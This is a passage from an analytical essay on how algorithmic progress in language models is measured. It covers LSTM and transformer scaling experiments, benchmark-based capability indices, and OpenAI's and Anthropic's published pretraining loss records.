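The 7.9-fold gain applies at a loss typical of transformers trained with 10^15 FLOP, which is about 1/400 of the compute at the low end of the range that covers most of the Ho et al. data. To test whether the gain changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes and extrapolated it to the others. They also turned off dropout, which LSTMs had needed on small corpora. This cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats, so the LSTM baseline is stronger than the one an unchanged historical recipe would have produced.

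The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. In the 2025 version of the paper, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The modern and retro transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate. The revised version estimates the total gain from algorithms at about 20× for 10^16 FLOP.

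A small difference between two exponents is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that the loss above the irreducible floor is a/C^p for the LSTM and b/C^q for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute C′ such that a/C′^p = b/C^q, so the gain is

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows as a power of compute if q is larger. Gundlach and colleagues found a transformer exponent of about 0.094. With that value, an LSTM exponent of 0.067 would reproduce the rise from 7.9× to 20×.

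The other big scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to the Chinchilla paper's. Developers who followed Kaplan made their large models too big and trained them on too little text, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using published scaling laws instead of training models. In the 2025 version, the gain is 3.7× at 2023 compute levels, more than double what Ho and colleagues had estimated for PaLM.

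### Explaining the 22,000-fold figure

At small scale, known innovations account for far less than 22,000×. The 2025 version multiplies its measured 6.28× by estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for tokenizers. The product is about 60×, so 22,000× is more than 350 times larger. Most of this gap disappears when Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of a 2023 frontier model.

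| | November 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the LSTM at 5.3 nats | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Total gain at 2023 compute levels | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the LSTM-to-transformer change, on a logarithmic scale | 74% | 72% |
| Remaining gap to 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

They suggest that data selection, better tokenizers and many smaller innovations could account for the rest.

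However, the 22,000× covers only nine years, while the 3,360× total from Gundlach and colleagues covers eleven. Over eleven years, Ho and colleagues' rate gives 200,000×, about 60 times that total.

The choice of compute level shifts the result in the other direction. The 2025 version uses a trend line through notable models to set the 2023 frontier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the largest models of that time used about 10^25 FLOP. If the revised total applies to the same 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain grows about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute between 10^16 FLOP and the frontier. Extrapolating at that rate to 10^25 FLOP would give a gain of about 38,000×. The experiments could therefore account for much or little of the 22,000×, depending on where the extrapolation stops.

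### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's essay on software progress points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the paper infers gains up to 10^23. The fitted curves also use only runs of 10^16 FLOP or more, so the LSTM's slope comes from less than a tenfold range of compute. Between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, the gain would grow about 260-fold with an LSTM exponent of 0.067, but only about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.072.

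Poor tuning could also make the LSTM's slope look too shallow. Gundlach and colleagues concede this, and note that the field took years to find good settings for large transformers, whereas almost nobody has studied how to scale LSTMs. Retraining LSTMs at 10^19 FLOP would test the slope much better. A single H100 chip at 40 per cent of peak speed could do that much arithmetic in about seven hours. Training an LSTM would take considerably longer because it processes tokens one after another, but the experiment seems within reach of a university group.

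Some outside evidence supports a gain that depends on scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that its literature review and small tests found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues cite that team's estimate of a 20× to 50× gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers at around 10^19 FLOP. Their own extrapolation for 2017 is 91×, so the two estimates agree on little more than the order of magnitude.

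In a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic objects that the paper tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, including newer forms of attention and the Muon optimiser. Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023 and that these innovations came later. This is a fair defence of the paper as an explanation of the Ho et al. estimate, but the results therefore provide little evidence about progress since mid-2023.

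The 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. A commenter on the forum post about the paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, cites experiments in which these models saved 3× when they used an eighth of the network for each token and 6× when they used a thirty-second. The full difference appears only if each design is trained on the amount of data that is best for it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two further estimates, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20. These differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute, so a method whose gain Gundlach and colleagues treated as constant may also be scale-dependent.

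### Why a mixed sample has no single rate

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the estimated rate of progress depends on how large the models in the dataset are. From 2012 to 2023, the same innovations produced a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, which means the compute needed halved about every 30 months, and a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 frontier levels, which means it halved every 11 months.

Forethought makes a similar calculation from the 2025 version for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, the gain was 21,400×, meaning the compute needed for the same performance halved about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, or a halving every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the arrival of the transformer, so progress after that would look far slower.

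Most of the Ho et al. data lies between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. If the gain over an LSTM grows 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 40 times larger at the top of that range than at the bottom. Ho and colleagues' equation uses the same exponents for all designs, so it cannot represent a transformer curve that is steeper than the LSTM curve. In the fit, the extra gain probably goes partly to the compute exponents and partly to the date, since later models in the data tend to be larger. The resulting rate is an average over the sample, and adding more small models would change it even if the history of the field were the same.

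The choice of baseline affects the estimate as much as the compute range does. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year, with no change in design. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, which would look like the compute requirement halving every 17 months. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

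*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this point to dismiss the eight-month figure as mostly an artefact of the method, which goes too far. Someone in 2023 who had only LSTMs would have needed vastly more compute to match the best models, so the gain is real. But it would be a mistake to read it as a steady flow of new ideas, or to assume that it would have continued if compute had stopped growing.

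### The interval between measurements

How much scale-dependence inflates a measured rate also depends on the time between comparisons. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records a gain of 3.3×. If the company also trained a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute would be only 2.5×.

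The inflation is much larger if compute grows a lot between when a method is discovered and when its gain is measured. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method's gain rises from 1.1× to 4× as compute grows a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the effect on their figures small.

A dataset covering a decade is at the other extreme. In the 2025 version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's gain was about 91× at 2017 compute levels and 725× at 2023 levels. The additional factor of eight amounts to halving the required compute three times in six years, entirely because the compute used for training grew. A chain of yearly comparisons, each against the previous year's methods, would count the 91× once and leave out the factor of eight.

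Ho and colleagues' pooled halving time of 7.5 months implies 9.6 halvings over those six years. Removing three halvings, to account for the factor of eight, would lengthen the halving time to about 11 months. This correction is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because the fit probably already counted part of the factor of eight as compute.

### Separating data from methods

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, so their experiments can't show how much progress came from better data. To study this, Patel and Han ran an experiment in September 2026 that combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public datasets chosen to represent the same years, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe includes the architecture, optimiser, starting values and learning-rate schedule. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at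 five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best split between parameters and training tokens at each budget. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that mostly consist of multiple-choice questions. If they had used the models' loss on one text, the result would have depended on how closely each dataset resembled that text, as in the Pile experiment.

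At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in datasets from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12.0× and the improvement in recipes 3.7×:

| What changed | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Dataset only | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Both | 1.57× | 18 months |

The question-answering scores were quite noisy. The 2022 recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored higher than GPT-2 at the smaller budgets but lower at 10^19 FLOP, even though it had the lower loss on held-out web text. Patel and Han used at least three random seeds for each point on their scaling curves, but only one for each combination of recipe and dataset in the full grid. Their error bars also leave out most of the uncertainty from tuning, since they mainly adjusted the learning rate.

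The gains are also hard to combine. Patel and Han conclude that recipes and data contribute mostly independently, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across the grid. Yet multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, while 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years, so the two gains can't be read as shares of a 44-fold total. Perhaps gains in compute overlap, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer components, even when gains in test scores add up.

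Question-answering tests may also favour the newer datasets. Some makers of these datasets trained classifiers to select the pages that most improve a model's performance, and well-written educational text is likely to help with multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The Pile, a more varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The ranking might well be different on a programming test.

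It's also unclear whether the advantage of data would last at larger scale. Filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large model can run out of filtered text and have to repeat it. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks with compute until it's best not to filter. Small experiments can, however, understate the benefit of recipes, because many changes to model design are meant to keep large training runs from failing, and a run of 10^19 FLOP rarely fails in those ways.

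Training costs provide a rough check on these results. Nanochat, a small open-source model, can be trained to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data, though this division is a guess. If it is right, the last two factors, which are the only ones that reduce the number of operations, cut it 40-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, close to Patel and Han's 18 months.

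### Why the controlled estimates are slower

Most of the controlled estimates are slower than the 6.1 months from Ho and colleagues' preferred equation, partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, so it misses the change from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues include that change but leave out data, and their LSTM uses settings from 2017, so their total misses much of what researchers learned about training LSTMs between 2012 and 2017.

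Better data can't be the main reason for the faster observational rate. Most of the models in Ho et al. trained on the benchmark's own training text, and the dataset did not improve for those that trained on nothing else. In any case, selecting educational web pages would help less with predicting newspaper articles from 1989 than with answering questions.

Methods that reduce overfitting are a more likely reason for the difference, since they matter so much on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Gundlach and colleagues trained on plentiful web text, where dropout made their LSTM worse, so their experiments show no gain from these methods. If the methods account for much of the difference, both estimates could be about right for their own conditions, and the estimate of slower progress would be the better guide to models that see most of their training text only once. Retraining the same LSTMs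 and transformers on Penn Treebank, with and without these methods, would test this with very little compute.

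## Repeating the measurement with capability indices and company loss records

Patel and Han's controlled runs stop at 10^19 FLOP and the Ho et al. data stop in 2023, so neither provides much evidence about the largest recent models. Two newer kinds of evidence cover those models. The first is an index built from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of tasks such as mathematics or programming, used in place of perplexity. The second is the companies' own loss records, which OpenAI published in November 2026 and Anthropic in December.

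### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark can't measure a long trend, because early models all score near zero on it or later ones all score near 100 per cent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues link easy tests to hard ones through the models that took several of them. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

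score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit uses no dates or compute figures. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change how well it fits, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These values predict scores of 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates, uses the same method in different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit of the original scale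 is about 24 index points.

To estimate algorithmic progress, they add training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The coefficient k is the gain from compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms. The average k across the three Llama families was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The 6× a year quoted earlier is exp(0.297/0.168), and it ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50× across the families. The 9× for the most efficient models ranges from 3× to 40×. Matching later models directly to earlier capabilities was even less precise, giving results from 2× to 400×.

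Most of the uncertainty in the 6× estimate comes from k. A smaller k attributes more of the total rise, about 0.55 units a year, to algorithms. If k were 10 per cent smaller, the central estimate would rise to about 8×, and if it were 10 per cent larger, the estimate would fall to about 4×. The team estimated k from twelve models built by one company, then applied it to frontier models, few of which that company had built.

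### What the index gains and what it mixes in

The index covers mathematics, programming and general knowledge, whereas WikiText contains only encyclopedia articles. It needs no correction for tokenizers, and it can include closed models whose probabilities are unavailable to outsiders. It also explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the same models' time horizons, a separate measure.

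Its main simplification is that it reduces capability to a single number. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which company appears to be ahead. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different prompts and tools, which is the same kind of problem as mixing context lengths and strides in perplexity scores.

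The index also reflects everything after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 then write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table compares four OpenAI models by their loss on the company's own code and by their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The figures come from a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

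| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 is 22 points ahead in capability. Epoch AI's own index puts the gap at 18 points. If k is the value from the Llama families, doubling training compute adds about 2.8 points, so 18 points equal roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. If a dataset recorded only pretraining compute, nearly all of that gain would be counted as algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from compute used for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

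Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much of the index's rise happens outside pretraining. The study measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusted for tokenizers, and predicted the index from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement didn't show up in the loss.

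### Does the agreement with WikiText confirm the estimate?

A third approach, used in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, tracks the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. After restricting the sample to open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. The restriction was meant to remove the effects of competition, because a price war can cut the owner's margin on a closed model without any technical progress. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should stay closer to the cost of running it.

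That matches the 3× a year that Epoch AI derived from the WikiText data, and the index's 6× is fairly close. The problems with tokenizers, unknown-word markers and Wikipedia in the training data could not have affected the two newer estimates, so the agreement is some evidence that those problems did not create the whole WikiText trend.

The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for the rate itself. The WikiText interval runs from about 1.5× to 64× a year and the index interval from 1× to 50×, so almost any plausible result would have counted as agreement. The central estimates, 6× and 3× a year, differ by a factor of about 500 when compounded over nine years. The comparison is also partly circular, because Ho, Denain and colleagues cite consistency with the 2024 paper as a reason to trust their scale. Whitfill's objection, that developers choose their compute budgets partly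 by the quality of their methods, applies to both estimates.

The three estimates also measure different things. Prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, which can fall while the compute needed to train it rises. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier developers train on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla law recommends for a model's size, because a smaller model is cheaper to use. Developers therefore spend more on training to save money when running the model.

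Most of the index estimate may come from gains that WikiText can't measure. The yearly rise of 0.297 units in algorithmic quality is about 7 index points, almost the same as the 6.9 points that Ivanov found at a fixed pretraining loss. The two studies cover different models and dates, so the match could be a coincidence. But if post-training accounts for most of the 6×, the similarity between the 6× and the WikiText figure is only weak evidence that the WikiText figure is right.

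*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits poorly with any steady decline in compute requirements. It examined thousands of publicly released models and mapped the best score that developers could reliably reach with a given amount of compute. On most tasks this score stayed stable over time, with mathematical reasoning as the notable exception. If compute requirements had fallen threefold a year on every task, the score should have risen visibly. The results could still be consistent with falling compute requirements if average models caught up with the best ones, while the best ones improved mainly in the areas where post-training was concentrated.

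### OpenAI's loss record

Developers almost never publish the pretraining losses of their frontier models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's losses because the company wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. According to a news summary, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

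METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to a Swedish summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

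The choice of models can change the estimated speed-up much more than that. Most of the fall before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A line from GPT-3.5 to o3 falls by roughly 0.03 a year, which would make the later rate about five times as fast. A line from GPT-4 to o3 falls by only 0.004 a year, which would make the later rate about 40 times as fast. The speed-up is large either way, but its estimated size is sensitive to the choice of models because the later rate is divided by a very small earlier rate.

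Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's loss record may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 2 per cent fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.018 with no change in the model, which would hide most of a year's progress at the earlier rate. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid this problem. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

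Ord's other criticism is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Tests on Wikipedia have a similar problem. Ivanov's data allow a partial check, because the study scored its open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them did not change the result. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well, which is a reason to prefer several texts to one company's codebase. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on its models.

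### Why the record does not give a halving time

The record has dates and losses but no training compute, so it shows how fast OpenAI's models improved but not how much of the improvement came from algorithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that doubling training compute lowers the loss on OpenAI's code by 0.02. A fall of 0.156 a year then equals 7.8 doublings, which compute and algorithms have to share:

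| Growth in training compute per year | Doublings left for algorithms | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 1.5 months |
| 4× | 5.8 | 2.1 months |
| 16× | 3.8 | 3.2 months |
| 64× | 1.8 | 6.7 months |
| about 220× | 0 | no progress |

The loss saved by each doubling is also unknown, and a different value would change every row. Even compute figures would not be quite enough, because a small model trained for a long time has a higher loss than a larger model could have reached with the same compute. If OpenAI moved from small, heavily trained models to larger ones in 2026, its losses would have fallen without any new method. An outsider would need the number of parameters and training tokens for each model, and ideally a few smaller models trained with the same recipe, to estimate how much compute alone lowers the loss.

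According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that advanced the frontier. The outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 is about 40 times that limit. If Claude Fable 5 was among the models McCandlish meant, it beat GPT-4.5's index score 15 months later with at most a fortieth of the compute, so the compute needed to reach that score halved at least every three months. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high, the upper bound on the halving time rises to about eight months.

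### The missing break in the index

A pretraining speedup as sharp as the apparent one in 2026 should also show up in capability indices, but according to Techkoll, METR finds no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Progress of that kind raises benchmark scores but hardly changes the pretraining loss, and the balance between it and pretraining progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

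The table of four OpenAI models fits this account. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose quickly while loss stayed nearly constant. In 2026, gains from a faster fall in loss could have replaced some of those earlier gains, leaving the overall slope unchanged. This remains a hypothesis. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that scores on such indices may tend to form straight lines because benchmark makers design new tests in response to the latest models.

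### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As 机器之心 describes it, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may come partly from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

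The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared, and even that needs care. If one company's tokens are 20 per cent longer, its loss per token and the yearly fall in that loss are both about 20 per cent larger. Percentage rates would remove this difference but not all the others. For example, strings that no model can predict, such as random identifiers, raise the loss without adding to its fall, so progress looks slower in percentage terms on a codebase with many of them. Scoring both companies' models on one shared text, in bits per byte, would remove most of these differences.

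Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit development. As oaoage summarises, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

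The first two drawbacks also matter for measuring algorithmic progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, so a halving time based on loss would show no progress across them, although their scores on Anthropic's index were 130, 133 and 140. The second drawback is a stronger version of the scoring drift in published papers, because a company whose permission to train depended on its loss would have a strong incentive to keep it high.

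### When one company sets the frontier

The WikiText sample drew on more than 200 papers, but a frontier trend can depend on a handful of models from one company. That company's internal history then looks like a trend across the whole field.

OpenAI's break in 2026 may be an example. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong comment, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a new model around March 2026 then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Several increases in compute followed in quick succession. The comment offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. The losses are broadly consistent with it. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception, since it was larger and had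 a clearly lower loss. However, OpenAI evidently did not build on it, because o3 came out later with a loss close to GPT-4o's.

On this account, neither of METR's two slopes measures the underlying rate well. The slow one leaves out research that OpenAI had done but not yet used in a large model, and the fast one counts that research as if it had all happened in 2026. Averaging the two slopes over the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.05 a year, which is more than twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

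The earlier speed-up in the capability index raises the same issue. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also a LessWrong comment, nostalgebraist argues that this speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then led the frontier for a while. In this account, Anthropic also doubled its pace in late 2025 and took the lead in turn, so each speed-up came from one company rather than from the field as a whole.

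Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The table compares each company's best released model on four dates and shows the rise in index points per year between those dates.

| | July 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| Better of the two | 4 | 16 | 18 |

The scores support the first half of the argument well. OpenAI's pace jumped in 2024 while Anthropic's barely changed, and the combined frontier's pace tracked OpenAI's. OpenAI's slow start is somewhat uncertain because the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

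The result for the second half depends on one model, Claude Fable 5, which came out on the last day of the final period. If the period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model, the company's rate is 16 points a year instead of 22, only slightly faster than before. dprkay found similar sensitivity after redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which includes some unreleased ones. METR sees a speed-up of about 2×, but allowing for a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models reduces it to between 1.6× and 1.7×.

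The choice of benchmark matters in the same way. Epoch AI also looked for the 2024 acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single straight line fitted that index best, indicating no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Statistical tests for a break are not reliable enough to settle such disagreements. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran their own detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time.
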